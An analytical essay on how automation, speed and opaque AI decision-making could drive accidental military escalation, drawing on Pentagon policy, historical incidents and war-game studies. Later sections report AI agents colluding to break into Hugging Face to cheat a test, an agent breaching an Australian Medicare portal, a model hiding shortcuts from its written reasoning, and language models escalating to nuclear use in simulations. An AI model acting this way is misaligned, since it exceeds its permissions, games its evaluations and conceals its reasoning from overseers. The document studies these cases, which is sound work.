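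**Missile defence.** Warships and air-defence batteries have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, because incoming missiles can leave too little time for a person to respond. Johnson includes missile defence, with cyberspace and anti-satellite weapons, among the areas where something like a flash crash would be especially alarming. This seems too pessimistic for interceptors alone, because an interceptor destroys the incoming missile and leaves the launcher unharmed. The other side has nothing new to respond to, so the gain should be well below one.

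Two things could change that. First, a defensive system could fire the first shot by mistake. Leys describes a battery near a disputed border that mistakes a rival's routine air patrol for a missile. Second, Altmann and Sauer note that some automatic systems already target the source of incoming fire. Such a response hits the enemy's forces and can trigger the enemy's automated systems in turn.

**Nuclear forces.** A rapid loop of escalation between nuclear arsenals is unlikely because long-range missiles take many minutes to arrive. A country under attack has some reason to launch before its silos are hit, but it gains little by replying within seconds and usually does better to use the time to check whether the attack is real. Automation could still raise the nuclear danger through false warnings, or through a conventional war so fast that leaders fear losing control of their weapons.

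### Would faster machines leave leaders more time or less?

Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, gives several reasons to doubt the gloomier predictions in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He argues that many of them assume militaries will act against their own obvious interests. Militaries want weapons that work, so they have reason to avoid systems with serious safety flaws. They test new equipment, and the difficulty of validating AI for critical systems is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, so they have strong reasons not to give machines full control, especially over nuclear weapons. Horowitz adds that AI should be compared with real people, who get tired and angry and make fatal mistakes.

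These points are strongest for nuclear forces, Horowitz's main subject. They are weaker for a drone fight, where handing control to machines may be the only way to avoid losing. They also don't fully answer the problem of interaction. A military that wants its systems to work has reason to fix the defects it can find by itself, but it is less protected against a danger that depends partly on its rival's software.

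Horowitz's other main argument is that speed can help leaders think. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and officers need eight minutes to detect and confirm the launch, the leader has 12 minutes left. Better software that cuts the eight minutes to two would leave the leader 18. Horowitz suggests the extra time could allow slower, more deliberate reasoning and reduce the pressure to strike first because of a false warning. Scharre makes a similar case, and proposes an AI system designed to argue that an alarm is false, for instance by raising the possibility that somebody has loaded a training tape.

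This is a good argument, and it shows that "slower is safer" is too simple a rule. Fast detection lengthens the time available for a decision, while fast retaliation shortens it. But faster warning helps only if it is reliable and governments give people the extra minutes to decide. A military could instead use those minutes to launch its own missiles earlier.

Horowitz himself gives the counterargument, which concerns conventional war. If AI makes conventional fighting much faster, a government may fear losing so quickly that it never gets to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It may then adopt launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands, or pre-delegation, giving lower-level commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Either policy makes a false alarm more dangerous. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative,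 reports Horowitz's view that conventional autonomy poses a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability because a country fighting at machine speed can also be defeated that quickly.

Horowitz answers that nuclear war plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat, so one would not necessarily undermine deterrence. This is less reassuring when a state uses the same command and communications systems for conventional and nuclear weapons, as some do. In a fast conventional war, one side might destroy a radar or relay station because it was guiding conventional missiles, leaving the other side's leaders a few minutes to work out whether a nuclear attack was next.

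## How does unreadable decision-making add to the danger of speed?

Having a few minutes to respond helps leaders only if they can work out what they are responding to. That takes longer when systems are opaque, and speed has already reduced the time available. In the earlier worked example, the force would grow about 17-fold for every extra 30 seconds a supervisor spent trying to tell whether the machines were malfunctioning.

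Opacity does harm at slower speeds too. Two governments may spend a day deciding what a brief skirmish meant, and a wrong answer could start a war that the skirmish alone would not have started.

### Four things that might be readable

People who call for "transparent" military AI can have quite different things in mind. Take one of the uncrewed patrol boats near the disputed islands. Somebody might want to know about:

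- its outward behaviour, such as whether it will jam a boat that approaches at 30 knots
- the human control over it, meaning whether a person approved a shot, could have stopped it, or had no part in it
- its capability, such as how far it can see and what it can hit
- its internal reasoning, or how the software gets from radar echoes and camera images to a decision to fire

Knowing one thing about a system may reveal little else about it. People know that a strong chess program will almost certainly beat any human opponent, but few can predict its next move. A boat that picks its own targets might sail and shoot exactly like one controlled remotely. If a navy published its boats' neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, readers would see every number in it but still not know why a boat fires.

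The navy that owns the boat can't use it safely without a good idea of what it will do, what it is capable of and who can stop it. The navy also needs to know something about the software's reasoning, which matters most when a person has to judge the software's advice or find out why it failed. For a narrow task with plenty of testing, a navy might manage without understanding the reasoning, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

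A rival mainly needs to know what will make an autonomous boat react and, if it fires, whether a person meant it to. Rivals would also like to know what the boat is capable of, but its owner often has good reason to hide that. They need to know least about its internal reasoning. Soviet captains sailed close to American warships for decades without knowing what the American officers were thinking, and details of how software recognises a target are mostly useful for fooling it. A state could therefore become much more readable to its rivals without sharing any code, although they would still want some way to check what it told them.

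### Why operators can't always predict their own systems

Programmers write the rules for a traditional automated system, but a learned system gets its rule from a training process that adjusts up to billions of internal numbers until the outputs match many examples. Nobody chooses the resulting rule, and engineers usually can't work it out from the numbers.

Suppose a navy trains software on its boats to tell fishing vessels from attack craft, using 100,000 images that nearly all show fair weather. The software might rely on the long, straight wakes that attack craft leave, which works well in testing. In a storm, the wakes break up. The software will still give an answer, perhaps a confident one, but it can no longer tell the vessels apart by their wakes.

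In CNAS's 2021 report, Horowitz and Scharre give the example of self-driving cars, which may be safer than people in some settings but fail in situations that a human driver would handle easily. The problem is worse in military crises because they are rare and differ from one another. No country has a large dataset of real nuclear attacks for training a warning system.

Testing gives only limited assurance that a system is reliable. A system that passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble the situations the system will face.

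Hand-written rules are only a partial solution, because a complex set of them can also surprise its users. But engineers can usually find out afterwards which rule the system applied.

Crews can also learn how a system behaves by working with it, but frequent updates make some of that knowledge outdated. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense, set a goal in its January 2026 AI strategy of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Newer models may well be more reliable, but crews would have little time to learn where each one fails.

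### Advice that nobody can check

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an approaching ship is about to attack. A decision-support system then warns of an attack. In tests, the system caught 90 per cent of attacks and raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless approaches. If those rates hold in this case, the warning should raise the commander's estimate to 67 per cent. If bad weather has pushed the false-alarm rate up to 50 per cent, the estimate should rise only to 17 per cent. If the warning is based on the same radar track that already worried the commander, the estimate should hardly rise.

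A commander who can't see the grounds for the warning can't tell which of these cases applies, and can do little but accept the warning or ignore it. When time is short, commanders are tempted to accept it, because an officer who overrides a correct warning will have to answer for the deaths, though a few false alarms make it tempting to ignore the next warning. Either way, the commander is formally in the loop but adds very little to the decision.

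Explanations could help, but people need time to read them. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 120-word explanation takes half a minute. An officer with 12 minutes to judge a missile warning has time to read it. In a drone fight with two-second round trips, 15 round trips would pass before the officer finished reading. A display showing which sensors agree would be quicker to take in than a paragraph.

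A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, so the best explanation is one the officer can check against something else. In 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five missiles without giving reasons, but Petrov could still check the warning against his expectation that a real American first strike would involve far more.

Explanations are therefore most useful in work such as missile warning and campaign planning, where people have minutes or days to decide. The January strategy includes a project called Agent Network to develop AI for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). For weapons that operate at machine speed, operators have to understand the weapons' behavior before launch, through testing and limits on where and when they may fire.

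### What the Pentagon's "traceable" principle asks for

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in combat and other uses. One is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that "relevant personnel" should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how to operate it. The principle also calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

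This is a fairly modest standard of operator legibility. The relevant personnel are the department's own, so rivals learn nothing directly. A program office could also keep excellent records of its data and tests and still be unable to explain why a network fired at a fishing boat.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, goes further by calling for technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel" and controls that trained operators can readily understand. However, the explainability clause requires only what is "appropriate" given the possible consequences of a mistake. Scharre (2023) noted that this clause was new and linked it to the 2020 principles and the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks that are often hard to explain.

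The traceable principle still formally applies. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, treats the 2020 principles as current policy. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, did not mention or repeal them in the January strategy. But he ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with that strategy, and he wrote in it that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The principles come from a departmental memorandum, so the board could probably waive them.

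Compliance was patchy even before that. In the summer of 2025, GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. For four of the projects, respondents said no requirements matched the department's "Responsible AI" tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). For three, they didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The department has at least 378 AI projects, so a sample of ten can't show how common these gaps are. The office that oversees responsible use was also understaffed, with only three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

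The directive's wording is more likely to change than the principle's. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the department would limit the danger if it shortened testing or gave commanders less room for judgement. The department may have replaced the 2023 text since then.

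### Was it an order, a rule or a fault?

Suppose an uncrewed boat fires on a coastguard cutter and kills two sailors. Horowitz and Scharre ask whether the victims' government should interpret such a shot as a deliberate signal from the other side's leaders or as an accident. Elsewhere they describe another possibility, in which the machine follows its programming but does something its commander would not have wanted a person to do in the same situation.

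The best response depends on what caused the shot, but the three possible causes look the same to the cutter's crew. If leaders ordered it, the victims' government has to work out what those leaders want and how to deter another shot. If a rule triggered it, the same thing will happen whenever a boat meets the same conditions, so the government urgently needs to identify those conditions and avoid them until the system's owner changes the rule. If a fault caused it, retaliation would punish the other side for a shot nobody decided to fire.

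The speed of the shot is only weak evidence of whether anyone intended a clash. If a warship follows a target for ten minutes before firing, its captain has had time to ask for permission. If a boat fires a fifth of a second after detecting the cutter, no person can have approved that particular shot. But somebody may have loosened the firing rules that morning, hoping to provoke a clash.

If the boat's owner honestly blames a malfunction, the other side may not believe it, because a government that attacked on purpose would have every reason to say the same thing. The owner also may not know what happened. If engineers need three weeks to find out why the network fired, their president has nothing reliable to say on the phone that night. So when operators can't read their own system, rivals have a harder time reading it too.

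Confusion can continue after leaders have agreed to stop fighting. Horowitz and Scharre point out that commanders can't recall an autonomous craft while it is out of radio contact. If it keeps shooting during a ceasefire, the other side may conclude that the ceasefire was a trick. Human forces have had the same problem. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet reached them.

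### Does written reasoning solve the problem?

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. A military could use such a model for decision support, save the text, and read it to find out why the model recommended a strike. This would work well if the text reliably showed what led to the recommendation, but training can make it less reliable.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

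Even at the lower figure, the model omitted about one in nine shortcuts from its written reasoning. The higher figure is more than one in three, and arose by mistake. Both come from a single training run on a commercial model and may not carry over to a military system, but similar pressures could easily arise there. If reviewers penalize every log that mentions shooting first, a model may learn to recommend it without mentioning it in the log.

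Written reasoning is still useful to an operator if developers avoid rewarding or penalising it. A bad reason for a strike in the log is strong evidence of a problem, though finding only good reasons is weaker evidence that there is none.

A rival would learn much less from the log, because the owner could forge it or supply a real one from a different version of the software. The rival would need some way to inspect the software actually running on the boat. Many weapons also rely on image-recognition software that produces no written reasoning.

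### Aren't human commanders opaque too?

Perhaps states can live with opaque machines, since they have long dealt with human commanders whose thinking nobody can see. Governments have often misjudged one another's commanders. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that leaders have imperfect control over human forces, and that a rival may not know whether an officer acted on orders.

One reason for doubt is that rivals have long experience dealing with people. Most officers don't want to die, and many will hesitate before doing something that could start a war. Machines may not behave this way. Horowitz and Scharre point to AI agents that have played computer strategy games with superhuman aggressiveness, and to poker and Go programs that change their style and how much risk they take in ways people would find psychologically difficult. They doubt that those programs would transfer well to combat.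 But an officer who faced a machine with similar traits might mistake it for a reckless human, and would probably misjudge what it would do next.

People can also reinterpret their orders. Horowitz and Scharre give the example "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which a captain can apply sensibly to a situation nobody foresaw. With a conventional autonomous boat, the commander has to turn that order into specific rules beforehand, and the boat will follow them even when they no longer make sense. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand such broad guidance. Today's language models can interpret it quite well. But a system that interprets its orders is harder to predict than one that follows a fixed rule, so it may be less readable to a rival.

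The objection is strongest for simple machines. A boat that always jams anything moving faster than 30 knots and never fires first would be easier to read than any captain, if rivals could be sure it followed those rules. Rivals might also get to know learned systems by meeting them at sea for years, as they have with people, but only if the systems stay roughly the same. Captains differ from one another and a navy replaces them a few at a time, so one strange captain is a local problem. A software update can change the behaviour of every boat in a fleet overnight, and a rival that has spent a year learning the old behaviour may not know it has changed.

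## What do real incidents show?

No one has recorded a flash war, so real incidents can only test parts of the argument. In most of the military incidents, software gave people wrong information and somebody had the authority to disregard it. Whether they did depended on how much time they had and whether they had anything to check the software against.

### Petrov's five minutes

In the false alarm of 1983, the Soviet satellite system rated the reliability of its alert as "highest". Petrov spent about five minutes deciding what to tell headquarters. Radar crews told him they saw no missiles, but the protocol was to go by the computer, as he recalled in a 2013 BBC interview. He thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he reported a malfunction.

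Petrov did call his superiors, although *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes him as choosing not to alert them. His judgment was valuable because he had evidence that the computer lacked.

This is good evidence that a pause can stop an error from growing, which is the second step of the argument. But it is only one case, and by Petrov's own estimate the odds were close to even. He believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. Soviet leaders would still have had some minutes to ask about the radars, so saying that he alone prevented a war overstates his role.

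### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to track and classify objects and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft seemed to be heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, got no reply and fired. The inquiry found that the software's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. It also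 found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The second shoot-down happened on 2 April. As Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, a battery's computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready" to prepare for firing. But the system was in automatic mode, so it launched interceptors as soon as it could. They hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White. People were involved right up to the launch, but the officer didn't know that the order amounted to an order to fire.

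A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army trained its operators to trust the software. This approach makes sense under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, though, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq made nine ballistic-missile attacks, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, there were up to about 2.5 million chances for a unit to misjudge a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in a million would produce two or three shoot-downs, and there were two.

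These cases support the claims about speed and opacity better than Petrov's does. A minute was enough time to send a query but apparently not enough to question the software's label. The cases are much weaker evidence about escalation, because the victims were on the same side and had no reason to retaliate.

The one incident resembling an exchange came the day after the Tornado's loss, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot, mistaking it for an enemy radar, fired a missile that damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange went no further. Unlike two rival navies, both crews answered to the same command, which could tell them what had happened.

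### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with the episode.

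An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intelligence from intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

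The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

People were involved at every step. An analyst asked the chatbot the question and decided to circulate its answer. Other people read the report, believed it and planned an operation. No weapon was set to fire by itself, and a boarding party would have had to board the ship in person. A rule requiring human approval for every use of force would have made no difference, because the operation already complied with it.

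Despite the speed of the machines, people still had time to check the report. CNN's account gives no timetable, but a cargo ship sailing at 15 knots needs a whole day to cover 670 kilometres, so the military probably had at least hours, and perhaps days. Petrov had only minutes and used them to look for other evidence. Here the check came very late, although it was apparently not hard to do once somebody tried. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) quotes one of CNN's sources as saying that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". That seems a fair description, since AI shortened the time it took to produce a convincing report and nobody seems to have used the time saved to check it.

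The episode is therefore mainly relevant to the fourth step of the argument, in which people misread a situation and then act deliberately. It also supports the warning that decision-support software can be dangerous even if it never controls a weapon. If the boarding had led to a fight, the escalation would have been accidental even though commanders ordered every move.

Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. But she thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its basis.

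The chatbot may also have created a false impression of agreement between sources. An officer who reads that public records and intercepted communications both support a conclusion will normally count them as two pieces of evidence. If one chatbot interpreted both, a single mistake could account for the conclusion. CNN's sources also said that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools and have no single standard for verifying AI output, so a reader would have had little idea how the report had been checked.

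One source's claim that the episode "almost started a war" is possible but probably too strong. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. The inspectors found no such chemicals. Washington refused to apologise and Beijing was furious, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding during a regional war would have been much riskier than an agreed inspection, since the crew might have resisted or a Chinese warship might have been nearby. Even so, Washington and Beijing would have had to make several more decisions before a boarding led to war. The *Yinhe* case also shows that American intelligence could be wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo long before chatbots existed.

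The US government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. A Defense Department official told Ornedo that the US military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning".

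The account therefore rests on anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The type of chatbot may not matter much, as a former senior official said the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. It would be more useful to know how the officials discovered the error. They may have caught it in a routine review, in which case the system worked, though with very little margin, or the military may have been lucky that one sceptical officer happened to ask a question.

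*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quoted analysts but no officials. Shen Yi of Fudan University called for arrangements to keep technical failures from turning into security crises, and said these need not involve sharing core algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommended the old practice of checking information against several sources. Following Tian's advice would probably have been enough in this case, and the United States could do so without any agreement with China.

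### Errors that nobody caught in time

Somebody found the mistake about the ship, but apparently nobody caught the one that led an American strike to hit an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in Maven, a command-and-control system made by the company Palantir, though Maven's role is still uncertain. The school was one of about 1,000 targets that American forces hit that day, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, but it's still hard to believe that each target got a thorough review. Palantir later changed the system so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

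The Israeli magazine +972 reported a similar problem early in the Gaza war. Its sources said officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying suspected Hamas members, and spent about 20 seconds on each target, although the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military disputed this account and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

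At that error rate, 1,000 approvals would include about 100 mistakes. An officer who approves every name catches none of them, even if the rules clearly require a person to decide. These are mainly failures to protect civilians in wars that governments had chosen to fight. They matter for escalation because militaries could repeat the same habits in a crisis with a rival that can hit back.

### Software agents that crossed boundaries

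In each of those cases, people decided to act on what software produced. Two civilian incidents in 2026 more closely resemble machines starting something that nobody ordered. Both involved OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves.

In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skills. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that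 the break-in was unethical and outside their assignment, but they took part anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

The first message dates from the evening of 8 July and the attack peaked on 11 July, so people had days rather than seconds to notice. Once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent of the agents active on the shared message board quickly joined it. Activity fell sharply by the morning of 12 July, largely because the break-in had produced little that helped with cheating and because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, much as a drone swarm might stop when it runs out of ammunition.

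This is the best evidence in the record for the third step, that interacting systems behave in ways nobody tested. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that they probably could not have reached separately. A developer who tested one agent at a time could easily have missed this. But the agents all belonged to one company and were cooperating, so this was not a case of two opponents provoking each other. If a government had been the victim, it would have seen hundreds of programs working together for days and reasonably suspected an organised campaign by another state.

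The other incident happened in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

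The three-month delay is more worrying than the damage. The agent belonged to a private company from a friendly country, and Australia had little reason to suspect an attack by the United States. If an agent working for one country's military had instead entered a rival's health system during a crisis, and the rival had found it first, the owner's explanation would have sounded like an excuse. An incident hotline would help only if the owner knew what its software had done and was willing to report it promptly.

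### How much autonomy is already in the field?

Neither OpenAI's agents nor the chatbot in the ship case controlled weapons. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones with software that follows a target after an operator has selected it, so the drone can complete its attack when jamming cuts the radio link. The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is further evidence that autonomy has moved from trials into combat. This supports the first step of the argument, since neither army can easily accept having drones that fail under jamming while the other's keep flying.

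It does little to support the later steps. A drone that can finish an attack without its operator is still very different from a swarm that fires because the other side's swarm has moved. Russia and Ukraine had also been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years by then, so a drone strike could worsen the war but not start it.

### Why is there no spiral in the record?

These cases involve a good deal of error and misplaced trust, and in the Medicare case a very late warning to the victim, but in none of them did two opposing sides' machines drive each other to escalate. The Patriots fired at friendly aircraft. The Chinese ship never reacted, and its crew may not have known that anyone was planning to board. OpenAI's agents influenced one another, but they were all on the same side.

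A war between states would be hard to hide, so the absence of a flash war is real evidence. Even automatic missile defences, in service for decades, haven't started one. This fits both the view that interceptors alone are unlikely to contribute to an escalation spiral and Horowitz's argument that militaries have their own reasons for caution.

Rivals' automated forces have rarely faced each other with permission to shoot. Suppose they had done so 20 times without an escalation spiral. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true risk could still be as high as 14 per cent per encounter, and new software could make it higher. This shortage of real cases is one reason researchers turn to simulated crises.

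Smaller incidents are also easier to hide than wars. The public learned about the Chinese ship months later, and only because four people talked to reporters. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published, although they reported no important undisclosed redactions. The Decoder reports that METR, the evaluation group where two of the three investigators work, has since urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Militaries are usually more secretive than AI companies, so there have probably been more near misses than the public record shows, though outsiders can't say how many more.

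A short spiral might happen without anyone recognising it. If two groups of drones in Ukraine triggered each other's attacks and destroyed one another in half a minute, commanders on both sides might record only heavy losses, which occur every day in that war. To identify the cause, an investigator would need both sides' logs, with clocks synchronised to within a fraction of a second.

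## What do war games and simulations show?

Researchers can study how a flash war might start by simulating a crisis many times and changing one feature at a time. People have played some of these games, and language models have played others. The results are decent evidence about when players choose to escalate, but much weaker evidence about the effects of machine speed, because in most of the games the players took turns or answered a single question.

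### People at the table

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the game closest to the flash-war argument. Players fought a simulated conflict with crewed and uncrewed forces and chose how much autonomy to give their systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve. If leaders did the same in a real crisis, they might hand control to machines just when a mistake would be most dangerous.

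This supports the argument, but it is one exploratory game, and Wong and colleagues themselves recommended playing more scenarios. Tabletop games are also poorly suited to testing speed. They include no machines that fire within milliseconds, so a designer or umpire normally has to decide how the automated forces respond. Such a game can show that sensible people might escalate unintentionally, but not that real software would create the conditions for it.

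Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran war games that suggest countries respond with more restraint to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country shot down a reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed drone, and three learned that its crew of four had died. All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they were told, chance would produce this split only one time in 35. The effect is therefore probably real, despite the small number of games.

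Lin-Greenberg's later book adds surveys and historical cases. In it, he argues that countries use force more readily when they have drones, but that the resulting incidents are less likely to escalate, according to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025). If drones tripled the number of incidents but halved the chance that each one escalated, the expected number of escalations would still rise by half.

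Lin-Greenberg's teams responded to a script and had no live opponent, so the games could not produce an escalation spiral. They are most informative about what leaders do after a skirmish. The teams that lost a drone are a reassuring guide to what might follow if two fleets of uncrewed boats sank each other, but the teams that lost a crew are a better guide if an uncrewed boat killed two sailors on a coastguard cutter. Lin-Greenberg told Dizikes that it is still an open question what will happen as more drones become autonomous.

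Jacquelyn Schneider's games at the Hoover Institution are relevant to opacity, although they involved a cyber weapon rather than AI. Schneider describes them in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*. Players were on the brink of nuclear war, with no clear way to calm the crisis or win. They then received a new means of attacking the enemy's nuclear command system and were told that nobody knew how much the attack would disrupt or for how long. Players tended to dismiss this uncertainty, and those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most likely to use the weapon and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal.

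Schneider expects similar overconfidence with AI. That's plausible, though a cyber weapon that might fail is different from an adviser that might be wrong. These players ignored a warning, so attaching one to an opaque system may not make it safe.

### Language models as players

In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider listed human players among the defining features of a war game. By that definition, most recent "AI war games" are not war games. They are still worth studying because armed forces have begun to use language models for advice, but they provide evidence about how the models behave and only indirect evidence about how a government would.

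Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024. In each run, one language model played eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, though Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that violent and nuclear actions were rare outliers. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, a stage in which developers reward the answers people prefer. Those models are now several generations old, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues found similar problems in 12 later models in 2025, and that better reasoning did not remove them.

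Users might be able to fix much of this with better instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested that idea in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using Rivera's game with its neutral starting situation and a small model called Mistral-7B. They scored every action from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran each version of the game ten times. With the default settings, the average score was 6.37. Asking the model to write privately about de-escalation before it acted cut the average by 57 per cent, to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the average to 3.33. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

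The default model took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per nation per game, or about six across all eight nations and ten games. It took none with the de-escalation prompt. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that a user can change a model's behaviour with little effort, but escalation still rose during the 14 days even with the best prompt. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so the calmer model may simply have been making concessions. If fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve escalation, a careless or hawkish user could presumably raise it just as easily.

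In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested what makes a model more willing to go to war, without simulating an opponent. He wrote five scenarios, such as a humanitarian intervention and an attack on a breakaway island, and varied seven facts in each, which produced 640 versions. He gave each version to GPT-4o mini 100 times and had it rate its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. The average was about 35. High public support at home added 26 points and good odds of victory added 23. International condemnation subtracted nearly 10, and heavy civilian deaths had a smaller effect. Other models mostly responded to the same two main factors, but their average willingness ranged from 2 to 39, so the choice of model could matter more than any single fact he varied.

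### Frontier models in a nuclear crisis

In the richest of these experiments, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), two models played against each other, each in charge of a rival nuclear power. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

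At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

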